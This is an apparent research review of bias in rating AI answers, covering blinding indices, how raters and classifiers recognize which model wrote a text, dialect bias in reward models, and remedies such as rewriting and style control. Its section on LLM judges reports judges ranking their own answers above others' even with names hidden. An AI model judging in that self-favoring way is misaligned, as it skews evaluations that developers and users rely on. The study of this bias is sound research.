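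Hiding names on the paper doesn't help if reviewers have seen them elsewhere. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) studied about 5,000 ICLR submissions from 2019 and 2020, when review was double-blind but authors could post their papers publicly. Well-known authors who had posted their papers by the end of the review period had a higher acceptance rate than those who had not. Among the least-known authors, those who had posted had a lower rate. The gap in scores for well-known authors was statistically significant only when reviewers had low or medium confidence in their own expertise. This fits the idea that people rely on an author's reputation when they can't easily judge the work. However, the data are correlational, and well-known authors may choose to post their best papers.

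Some journals let authors choose whether to be anonymous. Shah reports that authors anonymized 22% of papers at IOP Publishing's journals, and that the policy raised the acceptance rate of papers by lower-prestige authors by 5.6%. The most prestigious authors were less likely to use the option, so reviewers could have come to associate a missing name with lower status.

Together, these studies support the claim that visible names can help prestigious authors, but the size of the benefit is uncertain and probably varies between fields. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments are few, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions. The evidence on gender is weaker than the evidence on prestige.

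### Do paid raters resemble code reviewers?

Paid raters of AI answers are more like Google's readability reviewers than its ordinary code reviewers. Someone else assigns their work, they aren't on the author's team, and the author can't message them about it. They are unlikely to identify a human author they have never met, just as readability reviewers could name the author in only 4.6% of cases. Raters who don't choose their tasks also can't bid for work by famous authors, as reviewers could at WSDM.

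The drawbacks of anonymous code review at Google mostly don't apply to raters. They don't have to check the author's permissions, adapt an explanation to a new colleague, or know the author's time zone. Hiding the source should cause fewer problems in routine comparisons of AI answers than it did at Google.

The resemblance is weaker when the authors are AI models. A random guess among Google's tens of thousands of engineers would almost never be right, but a rater who knows that an answer comes from one of five models would be right 20% of the time by chance. Many raters also use one of these models every day and have read hundreds of its answers, so they may recognize its writing as a Google engineer recognizes a teammate's code. In that case, the 76.6% success rate in ordinary reviews may be as relevant as the 4.6%. Neither figure applies directly to raters, because the engineers relied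 heavily on knowing who worked on which part of the code. The Google form also combined programming style with other features of the change, so it doesn't show how often style alone revealed the author.

Recognizing the author would also have different effects in preference data. Google's engineers have different teammates, so their personal likes and dislikes are spread over thousands of authors. Raters who recognize a popular model may share an opinion of it, and that model may have written much of the dataset. Their bias would then favor one consistent style, and a reward model could learn to prefer that style even though no rater saw the model's name.

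## Can people tell who wrote something once the name is removed?

Hiding an author's name blinds a rater only if the rater can't work out the author from what is left. Clinical trials have a similar problem, because a side effect can show patients that they received the real drug. Researchers check for this by asking patients which treatment they think they got and summarizing the answers in a number called a blinding index. The same calculation works for raters' guesses about authors.

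### The blinding index

In 2004, Bang and colleagues proposed a version that needs only one subtraction:

blinding index = share of correct guesses − share of wrong guesses

People who answer "don't know" count toward the total but not toward either share. The index runs from −1, when everyone guesses wrong, to 1, when everyone guesses right. At 0, correct and wrong guesses balance, as expected from random guessing. Trial researchers often treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding, but Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, call such cutoffs ad hoc and warn against relying on them too much.

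In Google's trial of anonymous code review, reviewers named the author correctly in 76.6% of reports on ordinary reviews and named the wrong person in 2.1%. The index is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, which here is 0.745. Zhu and colleagues asked the Mechanical Turk workers who saw no labels which of two texts a person had written, without offering a "don't know" option. For summaries, 56.9% of their guesses were right and 43.1% were wrong, so the index is 0.138.

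He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, applied the index to guesses about whether a human or an AI had made a measurement. Ten cardiologists checked 3,495 measurements of how well a heart was pumping, each made by either an AI system or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist), and then guessed which had made it. The AI could trace the heart's outline in every frame, but the researchers showed its tracing for only one heartbeat to make the AI's work harder to recognize.

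| Guesses | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, ordinary reviews | 76.6% | 2.1% | 21.3% | 0.745 |
| Google, readability reviews | 4.6% | 0.4% | 95.1% | 0.042 |
| Mechanical Turk, rephrasing | 50.1% | 49.9% | not offered | 0.00 |
| Mechanical Turk, summarization | 56.9% | 43.1% | not offered | 0.14 |
| Mechanical Turk, persuasion | 49.9% | 50.1% | not offered | 0.00 |
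| Cardiologists | 32.3% | 24.2% | 43.4% | 0.08 |

A blinding index can be low even when a few reviewers know who the author is. Google's readability reviewers named an author in only 26 of 526 reports, but they were right in 24 of them. Most of these reviews were effectively blind, but a few were not.

The index can also mislead if researchers calculate it for only one kind of author. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that they had, which gives an index of 1, but 19 of the 21 patients who received a sham treatment also thought it was real. Similarly, a rater who calls every text AI-written will be right about every AI text, even if they can't tell AI texts from human ones. Averaging the index for AI texts with the index for human texts corrects for this.

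### Two possible authors or thousands

The Google and Mechanical Turk figures are not on the same scale, because a random guess is much more likely to be right with two possible authors than with thousands. Suppose a rater recognizes the author of half the texts and guesses at random on the rest. With two possible authors, the rater is right 75% of the time, and the index is 0.5. With five, the rater is right 60% of the time, and the index is 0.2. With thousands, almost all the random guesses are wrong, and the index is about 0. If the rater answers "don't know" instead of guessing, the index is 0.5 in all three cases.

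Muñoz Laguna and colleagues consider the index poorly suited to trials with more than two treatments. For forced guesses among k equally common authors, a simple correction for luck is

share recognized = (share correct − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This gives 0.5 in all three examples. With two authors it equals the blinding index, so by this measure the workers recognized about 14% of the summaries. At Google, where people rarely guess right by luck, the share recognized is roughly the share of correct names, 77% in ordinary reviews and 5% in readability reviews.

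### Recognizing researchers from their papers

Reviewers of scientific papers fall between Google's two kinds of reviewer in how often they identify an author. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) collected reviewers' guesses at three 2016 conferences: ASE, on software engineering, and OOPSLA and PLDI, on programming languages. The review form invited reviewers to name an author if they thought they knew one. They named at least one author correctly in 9.8% of reviews at ASE, 25.6% at OOPSLA and 19.1% at PLDI. Most reviews contained no guess, but 72% to 85% of the guesses were right.

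The blinding index is 0.06 for ASE, 0.21 for OOPSLA and 0.12 for PLDI. These values are approximate, because the question was optional and some reviewers may have had a hunch they didn't write down. Reviewers who considered themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often than others but were mostly no more accurate. The chairs also heard committee members say they had been sure a colleague had written a paper, only to find out they were wrong.

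ASE reviewers relied mostly on their knowledge of the field to guess who wrote a paper. Asked what had informed their guesses, they mentioned the paper's topic 75 times, references to earlier work, data or code 31 times, a previous draft or review 21 times, and a talk three times. Raters of AI answers have few clues of this kind, because chatbots don't have research topics or give talks, so they have to rely mainly on how an answer reads.

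### Telling AI text from human text

Untrained readers are only slightly better than chance at telling human text from AI text, but they can improve with feedback. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one from a human text and the other GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants who received no feedback picked the human passage 55.4% of the time (an index of 0.11). Those told after each pair whether they were right reached 65.1% (0.30), and their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial.

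Participants without feedback did worst when they were most confident, and were wrong more often than right at the top of the seven-point confidence scale. Some held mistaken beliefs about AI writing and had no way to discover this. A rater's confidence about who wrote an answer is therefore weak evidence that the rater has recognized the author.

The Czech experiment suggests that frequent visitors to LM Arena could learn to recognize models by seeing their names after each vote, but telling many models apart may be harder than telling one model from a person.

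How often the Czech participants used AI did not predict how well they did. That seems to conflict with *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), which found that experience made a very large difference. Nine freelancers read 60 English articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The four who didn't use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, flagged 56.7% of the AI articles as AI-written but also 51.7% of the human ones, for an average index of 0.05. The five who often used language models for writing flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and only about 3% of the human ones, for an index of 0.89.

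The two studies measured different kinds of experience. Milička and colleagues asked how often people worked with AI for any purpose, while Russell and colleagues compared people who regularly wrote and edited with it to people who didn't. The English articles were also much longer than the Czech passages, which gave readers more clues. Russell and colleagues tested only nine people, too few to estimate how common this skill is. They first noticed it in one freelancer who did almost perfectly, but the four others they then recruited with similar backgrounds also did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

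The five experienced readers then judged 240 more articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of the full 300. Individually, they were less reliable. One caught 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none after the researchers instructed the model to write more like a person. Another, who had never used Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles but wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch, after flagging no human articles in the GPT-4o batch. That reader relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. Three other readers who were new to Claude did not have this problem.

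Experienced readers also looked for formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. Inexperienced readers tended to take any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, when people actually made more.

These readers knew their job was to find AI text, and they had to explain each verdict in a paragraph. A rater choosing the more helpful answer may pay much less attention to who wrote it. Some raters are still likely to be good at recognizing AI text, because companies that need good judges of writing may well hire people who write with AI every day.

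### Telling one AI model from another

In most preference data, both answers come from AI models, so a rater would have to recognize which model wrote each one. None of these experiments tested that. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, shows why recognition is plausible. Experienced professionals ranked unlabeled reports, spreadsheets, slides and other work by models and human experts. The researchers removed the models' names from the files but did not alter the style or content, and they acknowledge in a footnote that graders may still have recognized the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

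The footnote doesn't show how often graders noticed these habits. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report asking graders who they thought had written each piece, so readers can't calculate a blinding index. The graders had plenty of time to notice, since each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Some clues to authorship were also defects. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers used a new prompt telling the model to check its work and layouts, the squares disappeared and graders preferred the model's work five percentage points more often. Graders probably liked the cleaner documents better, but the squares could also have revealed that a machine made the file, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses the GDPval tasks with an LLM judge, and extracts the content and appearance of each file before the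 judge compares them. This could remove clues hidden in the files, but probably not habits of wording or layout.

The evidence that computers can recognize models is much better. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on 1,000 new answers from each. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

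The researchers then altered the texts to find out what the classifier relied on. Shuffling the words in each answer barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, so much of the information lay in which words a model used and how often. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another language model rephrased or translated the answers, so some of the information must have been in the content. In a separate test with four smaller models, asking for short answers lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered it to 91.4%. From only the first word or word fragment of an answer, a classifier could identify the model about half the time.

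Closely related models were harder to tell apart. Given answers from four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, a classifier picked the right size 59.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. When the answers came from a single model with different randomness settings, it did little better than a coin toss. Preference data that pairs two answers from one model, such as Anthropic's core dataset, therefore gives raters very little to recognize, while pairs from different companies' models give them the most. Cho and Kim found that trained classifiers can also often identify the models behind unnamed answers on LM Arena.

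### Authorship of code

Program code follows strict rules, but programmers still have enough freedom to develop habits. In 2015, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues described a way to identify programmers from these habits, known as code stylometry. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026), later work following their method uses three kinds of features: lexical (the words and values in the code), layout (such as indentation and blank lines), and syntactic (how the parts of the program fit together).

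To measure syntactic features, a computer converts the program into an abstract syntax tree, which *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026) defines as a hierarchy whose nodes each stand for a construct of the language. If one programmer adds up a list of numbers with a loop and another uses a built-in function, their trees will differ even if their names and spacing match. Automatic formatting can make the layout of two programs identical but leaves their trees largely unchanged.

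Recent studies apply these methods to code written by AI models. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports a test in which the best classifier, a language model trained for the task, was right 97.56% of the time. XGBoost, an older method that combines many decision trees, reached 92.2%. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) says earlier researchers identified with 94.5% accuracy which of five models had written a piece of C code. Its own classifiers for JavaScript were still right 91% of the time after minification, which strips out spacing and comments, usually shortens names, and leaves mostly the program's structure.

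### Why a classifier's success doesn't show that raters notice

Russell and colleagues tested people and software on the same articles. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught all 30 GPT-4o articles in the first batch and flagged none of the human ones. The inexperienced readers did hardly better than chance. The articles therefore contained enough information to tell whether a person or a model wrote them, but these readers didn't notice it or didn't know what it meant.

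A classifier has several advantages over a rater. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on 50,000 answers labeled with the correct model, and its only task was to name the model. It could combine small differences in the frequency of hundreds of words, which a person reading for meaning is unlikely to count. Similarly, a programmer comparing two solutions doesn't see their syntax trees side by side. Raters can have their own advantages, such as long experience with one model, but only a test on raters can show how much they notice.

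If a classifier can accurately identify authors by their writing habits, the reward model, which is also a trained program, might learn the same habits even if no rater noticed them.

### Does a guess act like a label?

Recognition affects preference labels only if it changes what raters choose. The simplest assumption is that a guess influences a rater exactly as an explicit source label would. A correct guess then shifts the preference by the label effect β, a wrong guess shifts it by β in the opposite direction, and "don't know" leaves it alone. The average shift is

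(share correct × β) − (share wrong × β) = blinding index × β

For summarization, where β was 0.81, this leaves an effect of 0.138 × 0.81 ≈ 0.11 after the labels are removed. With the rephrasing task's β of 0.69, the remaining effect would be about 0.51 if raters recognized authors as often as Google's ordinary reviewers did, and 0.03 if they did so as rarely as readability reviewers. The formula is only approximate even if the assumption holds. Averaging the workers' probabilities of choosing each summary, rather than their log-odds, gives a shift of 0.16 instead of 0.11, because guesses in both directions also pull the overall result toward an even split.

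The assumption could easily be wrong. A rater who is 60% sure of the author may be influenced less than one who reads the name on the screen, and many raters may never think about authorship unless someone asks. People who are best at recognizing AI writing may also feel differently about it from the people whose choices were used to estimate β. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues note that it is still difficult to estimate how much bias patients' beliefs cause, even in clinical trials.

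The cardiologists' guesses seem to have had little influence. When they thought the AI had made a measurement, they changed it by 3.64 points on average if the AI really had made it and by 3.82 if a sonographer had. When they thought a sonographer had made it, the averages were 3.38 and 4.00. The differences between guesses are small and go in opposite directions. But personal taste matters less in correcting a measurement than in choosing the better of two essays.

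Zhu and colleagues found a relationship between guesses and preferences among workers who saw no labels (chi-squared = 28.4, p < 0.00001), but they don't report the relationship's direction or strength. If the test compared guesses with preferences across all 5,400 unlabeled ratings, the correlation would be only about 0.07. The workers also guessed first and may then have chosen in line with their guess, so the study's design may have created the relationship.

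Asking for the preference first would avoid this problem, but the preference could then affect the guess. Milička and colleagues asked participants which passage was easier to read before asking which one was human. Among participants who received no feedback, the odds of a correct guess were 7.9 times as high when they had found the human passage easier to read. Many apparently assumed that the more readable passage was the human one. Feedback reduced the ratio to 3.4, as participants learned that readability was a poor guide.

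The conference reviewers may have done something similar. PLDI accepted 6.8% of the papers whose authors nobody tried to guess, 22.3% of those with at least one correct guess, and 25.0% of those with only wrong guesses. Recognizing a famous author can't explain why the last group did well. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers were more willing to attach a well-known name to work they already liked. But at ASE, guesses were not significantly related to acceptance.

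If raters guess this way, the blinding index can be high even when nobody recognizes an author's style. Suppose one of two models wins 70% of blind comparisons, and raters always guess that this model wrote the answer they preferred. They will be right 70% of the time, which gives an index of 0.4. Multiplying that index by β would predict a bias, even though the raters guessed after choosing and their guesses could not have influenced their choices.

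## Does bias remain in the writing style after names are hidden?

Hiding authors' names can weaken the bias that comes from knowing who wrote an answer, but raters can still recognize some authors from the text. Raters who don't recognize the author may also vote against an answer because they dislike a way of writing that the author shares with others. Hiding names doesn't change this preference, because raters still see the style.

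The Bradley-Terry formula can include both:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ + βg + γ(f_A − f_B))

Here Δ is A's advantage over B, excluding one feature of style. g is 1 if the rater thinks the favored author wrote A, −1 if the rater thinks they wrote B, and 0 if the rater has no idea. f_A and f_B are 1 if that answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is how much raters value the feature. Suppose γ is −0.5, group X uses the feature in 80% of its answers, group Y uses it in 20%, and the answers are otherwise equally good. Group Y's answers will then win about 57% of comparisons between the groups, even if g is always 0.

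Whether a rater's reaction to writing style is a bias depends on the feature. A reward model should learn to penalize habits that raters dislike because they make answers hard to follow. But when raters mark down a clear answer for its dialect grammar, they penalize people who write that way without improving quality. Many features, such as length or a confident tone, fall between these two cases.

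### Word choice in anonymous grant review

*Is Blinded Review Enough?* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2019) studied research proposals that the Gates Foundation received between 2008 and 2017. Reviewers didn't see the applicants' names, yet they gave women's proposals significantly lower scores. Differences in the reviewers, the topics and the applicants' earlier records did not explain the gap. But when the researchers adjusted for the wording of titles and descriptions, the gap was no longer significant. Women tended to use more specialized words than men, and reviewers preferred broader ones.

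The wording that earned higher scores did not predict better research later, which suggests that reviewers rewarded writing style rather than project quality. However, the evidence is correlational. Broad words can describe a broad project, so adjusting for wording may also remove some differences in substance. Reviewers might also have guessed some applicants' gender from the wording, although the results can be explained without this.

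Hiding names may be worthwhile even when such gaps remain. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field study of conference submissions, concludes that double-blind review is "not a cure-all" for inequities. But ratings with and without names were similarly good at predicting the quality of poster presentations and whether the work was later published, so seeing names added little accuracy while creating a risk of favoritism.

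### Dialect in reward models

Reward models receive no author names, so if they score two groups of writers differently, the reason must be in the text. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, which has its own grammar.

The researchers started with RewardBench, a public test in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer. Human raters made some of these choices, while others were based on the assumption that a strong model's answer is better than a weak model's. Removing programming questions left 1,843 pairs. The researchers used software to translate each prompt and both answers into African American English, first applying ten grammar rules and then respelling words to imitate pronunciation. In earlier tests on social media posts, speakers of the dialect had rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving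 meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

All 17 models were less accurate on the translated pairs, meaning that they scored the chosen answer above the rejected one less often. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, the chosen answer to the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" was a refusal. One reward model scored the refusal higher for the original prompt, but when the prompt was translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer that gave a PIN higher.

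Mire and colleagues then compared scores for the same answer in mainstream and African American English. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes (Cohen's d, where 0.8 is conventionally large) from 0.44 to 1.03. The models scored mainstream answers higher even when the prompt was in African American English (d from 0.34 to 0.85). An assistant trained on such scores would learn to answer in mainstream English no matter how the user writes.

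The result was different for 2,365 texts that people had written in African American English, mostly tweets, each paired with a human translation into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no clear preference. One possible reason is that tweets without a prompt are very different from the answers reward models normally score. Another is that the software's translations contain odd spellings, such as "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model could penalize as typing errors. The large effects on translated answers may therefore overstate the penalty for the dialect as people write it.

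The study doesn't show whether the models learned this preference from raters. Mire and colleagues think that the scarcity of African American English in preference data may explain part of the drop in accuracy, since a reward model can't learn much from so few examples. They also cite earlier research in which tweets in the dialect were more likely to be labeled "offensive", so some raters may well dislike it. Not all speakers of the dialect want assistants to use it, either. The paper cites an experiment by Finch and colleagues in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English.

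A later test changed the dialect of the question instead of the answer. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models reasoning problems in mainstream and African American English, with the same correct answer for both versions. Eight models scored the answer significantly differently depending on the question's dialect, but the direction varied with the task. On average, scores were higher with the mainstream question for algorithm problems (a gap of 0.43) and higher with the African American English question for logic (0.08) and planning (0.14). All the effects were small, with Cohen's d at most 0.25.

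This gap matters less for preference labels than it may seem, because the two answers in a comparison share one question. If the question's dialect raises or lowers both scores equally, the effect cancels out. The gap would matter only if the dialect affected good and bad answers differently, which could partly explain the drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found. The two papers show that reward models can respond to dialect, but they don't establish a single size or even direction for the bias.

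It is also hard to tell whether a reward model responds to the dialect as a whole or to particular words and spellings. Yang could identify which of the two varieties a model had just processed at least 99% of the time from the internal states of nine ordinary language models, so a reward model may be able to detect the dialect itself. But when Yang had the reward models score single words or word fragments as answers, those found only in the dialect texts scored higher on average than those found only in the mainstream texts. This suggests that the reward models do not simply penalize the dialect's vocabulary.

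### LLM judges and their own answers

Unlike most human raters, an LLM judge may have written one of the answers it is judging. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the September 2026 medical study, eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered 620 questions from practicing American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden, the order random, and instructions not to infer which model had written an answer.

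A judge might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so the researchers measured bias as the average rank the other seven judges gave an answer minus the rank its author gave it. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it third, the bias is one place.

With names hidden, judges showed an average bias of 1.22 places toward their own answers across all 620 questions. Showing the names on 200 of these questions lowered the bias only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. The bias varied much more between judges, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even judges with weak answers favored their own. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above a competitor's in only 18.8% of comparisons, but the other judges ranked its answers even lower.

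Most of this bias must therefore come from the answers themselves. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* suggests style, formatting and habits of reasoning as likely causes. It can't show whether judges recognize their own answers or just prefer answers like them, because the researchers never asked the judges which answer they thought was their own. Medical opinion could also be a cause, since a model that favors a certain treatment will recommend it and then prefer answers that recommend it too. In some cases the judge could even be right and the other seven wrong, but doctors had not finished checking the rankings.

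Names had a much larger effect in the blog-post experiment by Saraf and colleagues. Claude picked its own posts 60% of the time under its own name, 54% under ChatGPT's name, and far less often under Gemini's. Gemini picked its own posts 11% of the time under its own name and 51% under Claude's. The posts were the same each time, so the judges seem to have been influenced more by the reputation of the name than by loyalty to their own.

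Much of the contrast arises because the two studies measured different things. Suppose the name "Gemini" lowers an answer by two places in every judge's ranking, including Gemini's own. The medical study's measure would not change, because it compares Gemini's ranking with the other judges' rankings. A count of votes would reflect the name's full effect.

The medical study used only true names, which add little if the text already reveals the author, whereas Saraf and colleagues also used names that contradicted the text. Saraf and colleagues also asked judges to vote for the best of three posts, where a slight change of opinion can change the vote. When the same judges rated coherence, informativeness and conciseness separately, labels moved the ratings by at most 12 percentage points, compared with up to 50 for votes. The medical judges scored every answer on five criteria before ranking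 them, which may have made them less sensitive to names.

Neither result transfers directly to people. A human rater usually hasn't written either answer, so there is no human equivalent of the 1.24 places. People may prefer writing that resembles their own or that of an assistant they use every day, but these preferences will differ between raters and may partly cancel out. The effect of names may not transfer either. Labels influenced LLM judges more than people in the literary-style experiment but less than people in the logical-fallacy experiment, so measuring the effect on LLM judges doesn't show whether the effect on people would be larger or smaller.

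### Deleting clues and matching the format

The simplest remedy is to delete the parts of an answer that identify its author. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an early OpenAI system that searched the web and wrote answers with references. The researchers compared its answers with the highest-voted replies on a Reddit forum. Because those replies rarely include citations, the researchers removed citations and references from the system's answers before raters saw them. Raters preferred the system's answers to the Reddit replies 69% of the time.

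The researchers still called the comparison "less blinded" than they wanted, because the system's style differed from that of Reddit users. Some Reddit answers also contained links, which raters were told not to follow and which may have counted against those answers. A 69% preference is 0.80 in log-odds, about as large as the biggest label effect calculated earlier for people. But *WebGPT* doesn't report whether raters recognized the system or, if so, how they felt about it, so recognition could have raised or lowered the figure.

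Deleting citations also removes references that readers can use to check claims, and a reward model trained only on stripped answers would not learn to reward good sourcing. The researchers placed more trust in a second comparison, in which the human answers came from people who had used the same web browser as the system and had also provided references. Those answers were already similar in style to the system's, so nobody had to delete anything. Developers can make this kind of comparison only when they control how both answers are written, which Arena, for example, does not.

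Uniform formatting removes differences in headings, lists and bold type by showing both answers as plain text or in a single template. This removes some clues to authorship and prevents raters from choosing an answer because it looks more organized. However, it doesn't change the wording, and the classifier built by Sun and colleagues could still identify most authors from plain text.

Removing formatting does little harm to a short factual answer, but it can make a comparison of six products or a long piece of code hard to read. If raters never see formatting, a reward model trained on their labels also can't learn when a table is useful.

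### Rewriting answers in another style

A language model can also rewrite the answers to hide who wrote them. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on LLM judges. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The researchers focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong, because choosing it is then plainly a mistake. In these pairs, judges that identified the wrong answer as their own were more likely to choose it (correlation of 0.63).

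The lightest edit replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then chose the other model's correct answer more often. In a further test with four more judges, accuracy on such pairs rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, for example from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small. To check that the synonyms hadn't made the answers worse, the researchers had 30 people compare 500 answers with their edited versions, and these people saw no difference in quality. The same edits changed judges' preferences less when another model had written the answer.

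These results support recognition as a cause, but the four additional judges became only about 1 to 3 points worse overall at identifying their own answers, so recognition may not account for the whole improvement. The edit could also have changed something else that matters to a judge, such as how closely the wording matches what it would have written. Across all pairs, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, with changes ranging from −2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 to +5.4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

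Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having each judge paraphrase the other model's answer into the judge's own style. Judges became better at identifying their own answer and chose it more often when it was wrong, which suggests that style was not the only cause of self-preference. The researchers think that once the style was the same, judges relied on which answer they agreed with. They conclude that removing self-preference completely would require judges to ignore their own beliefs about what is correct.

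A judge that can't solve a problem may prefer a wrong solution whoever wrote it. Researchers can mistake this for self-preference if they count only the judge's votes for its own wrong answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), five judges had self-preference scores of 16% to 47% on a set of mathematics problems before correction, and −7% to 19% after it. Three of the judges, all Qwen models, still showed a statistically significant bias.

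For human raters, a third model would rewrite both answers in one neutral style. This should hide habits such as a favorite phrase or a characteristic opening, but it can't hide an author who is recognizable from the content, as Sun and colleagues found when they tested their classifier on rephrased answers. Rewriting also removes differences that raters may properly care about, such as when one answer is warm and clear and the other is stiff.

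Code is easier to rewrite safely because running it can reveal whether its behavior has changed. Mahbub and Feng had a separate model change the style of the judge's own programs, for example by replacing step-by-step loops with more compact expressions. They ran both versions on the problems' test cases and discarded the 2% whose output had changed. One judge, Llama 3.3 70B, then chose GPT-4o's correct program over its own faulty one in 50% of cases, up from 39%. The other, Llama 3.1 70B, stayed at 37%. Matching test output doesn't show that a programmer would find the two versions equally easy to read.

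### Adjusting for length and formatting afterwards

Statistical control leaves the answers as they are and adjusts the scores. Arena's leaderboard does this under the name "style control", which accounts for an answer's length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. For length alone, the formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ(ℓ_A − ℓ_B))

s_A and s_B are the adjusted scores of the two models. ℓ is the logarithm of an answer's length to base 2, so that it rises by 1 when the length doubles, and γ is the value of each doubling. The votes and the lengths go in, and a score for each model and an estimate of γ come out. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with a rival, a lead of 0.41, and its answers are always twice as long. If γ is 0.3, its adjusted lead is 0.11, and it would be expected to win only about 53% with answers of equal length.

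To estimate γ, researchers need pairs in which authorship doesn't fully determine length. If one model always writes twice as much as another, researchers can't tell from votes between those two alone whether people like its length or its content. Data from many models, whose answers vary in length, make the estimate possible.

A developer could use the same idea when training a reward model. A length term would capture the raters' preference for long answers during training, and the developer would leave that term out when scoring new answers. This would help only if the rest of the reward model did not learn to estimate length from the text.

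In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, longer answers tended to receive better ranks and scores. The researchers compared answers to the same question rated by the same judge, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a score 0.59 points higher on a five-point scale. In a second task, in which the models interviewed simulated patients, doubling the length was associated with ranks 1.66 to 3.00 places better.

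Completeness was one of the five criteria, and a longer answer may deserve a better rank because it covers more, so these figures don't show that judges reward padding. The main drawback of statistical control is that it discounts useful detail along with useless repetition. An experiment could separate the two by having raters compare an answer with a padded version that adds no information.

Controlling for length would not reliably remove self-preference either. When judges' own answers were longer than usual, the judges favored them less in the single-answer task, by 0.54 places per doubling of length, but more with the interviews, by 0.24 to 0.33 places. Statistical control also works only for features that someone has thought to measure. Adjusting for headings and length would not correct for a preference for broad words or a dislike of a dialect.

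Developers still have to decide which preferences to remove. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests reward models on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as length. It measures how often the reward model prefers the answer with the feature and how often that choice differs from people's. This can reveal a preference that the reward model has exaggerated, but not a bias that the human raters share, because their choices are the standard. If raters marked down a dialect and the reward model did the same, their choices would match and the test would miss the bias.

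### Labels for text that nobody will train on

When answers are rewritten or reformatted, raters choose between the edited versions. Their preference may not hold for the originals, which the developer may want to use to train the reward model. Statistical control avoids this problem.

Suppose answer A contains the right explanation in a confusing order, and answer B is clear but less complete. A rewriting model fixes the order of A's explanation, and the rater prefers A. If the developer attaches that label to the original answers, the reward model learns to favor the confusing text over the clear one. The rewriting model could also correct an error or drop a warning, hiding a difference that would have decided the rater's choice.

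Mire and colleagues faced a similar problem in their dialect test. They counted a reward model as wrong when its preference between translated answers disagreed with the label for the originals. They acknowledge that this assumes translation didn't change which answer was preferred, and they checked only a limited number of examples. Mahbub and Feng's human check is reassuring about replacing two words, but it doesn't cover their full paraphrases.

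Training on the edited answers keeps each label with the text that the rater saw. But the reward model then learns only from neutral text and has to score an assistant's ordinary answers, with their usual formatting and habits. It may score unfamiliar styles unpredictably, as the tweets in the dialect study suggest. The developer could rewrite every new answer before scoring it, but this would slow training, and the assistant would not be rewarded for writing clearly if the rewriting model always made its answers clear.

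Rewriting would probably give a consistent advantage to authors whose writing needs the most repair, and labels transferred to the originals would then reward their style. Random changes in preference might do only modest harm, as when Wu reversed a small share of labels, but rewriting is unlikely to produce random errors. A developer could measure the effect by having separate groups of raters judge the original and edited versions of the same few hundred pairs, then checking which authors gain from the editing. A gain could come from removing a bias or from repairing bad writing, so the developer would also have to read some of the pairs in which the preference changed.

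## What changes when the rater's identity is hidden?

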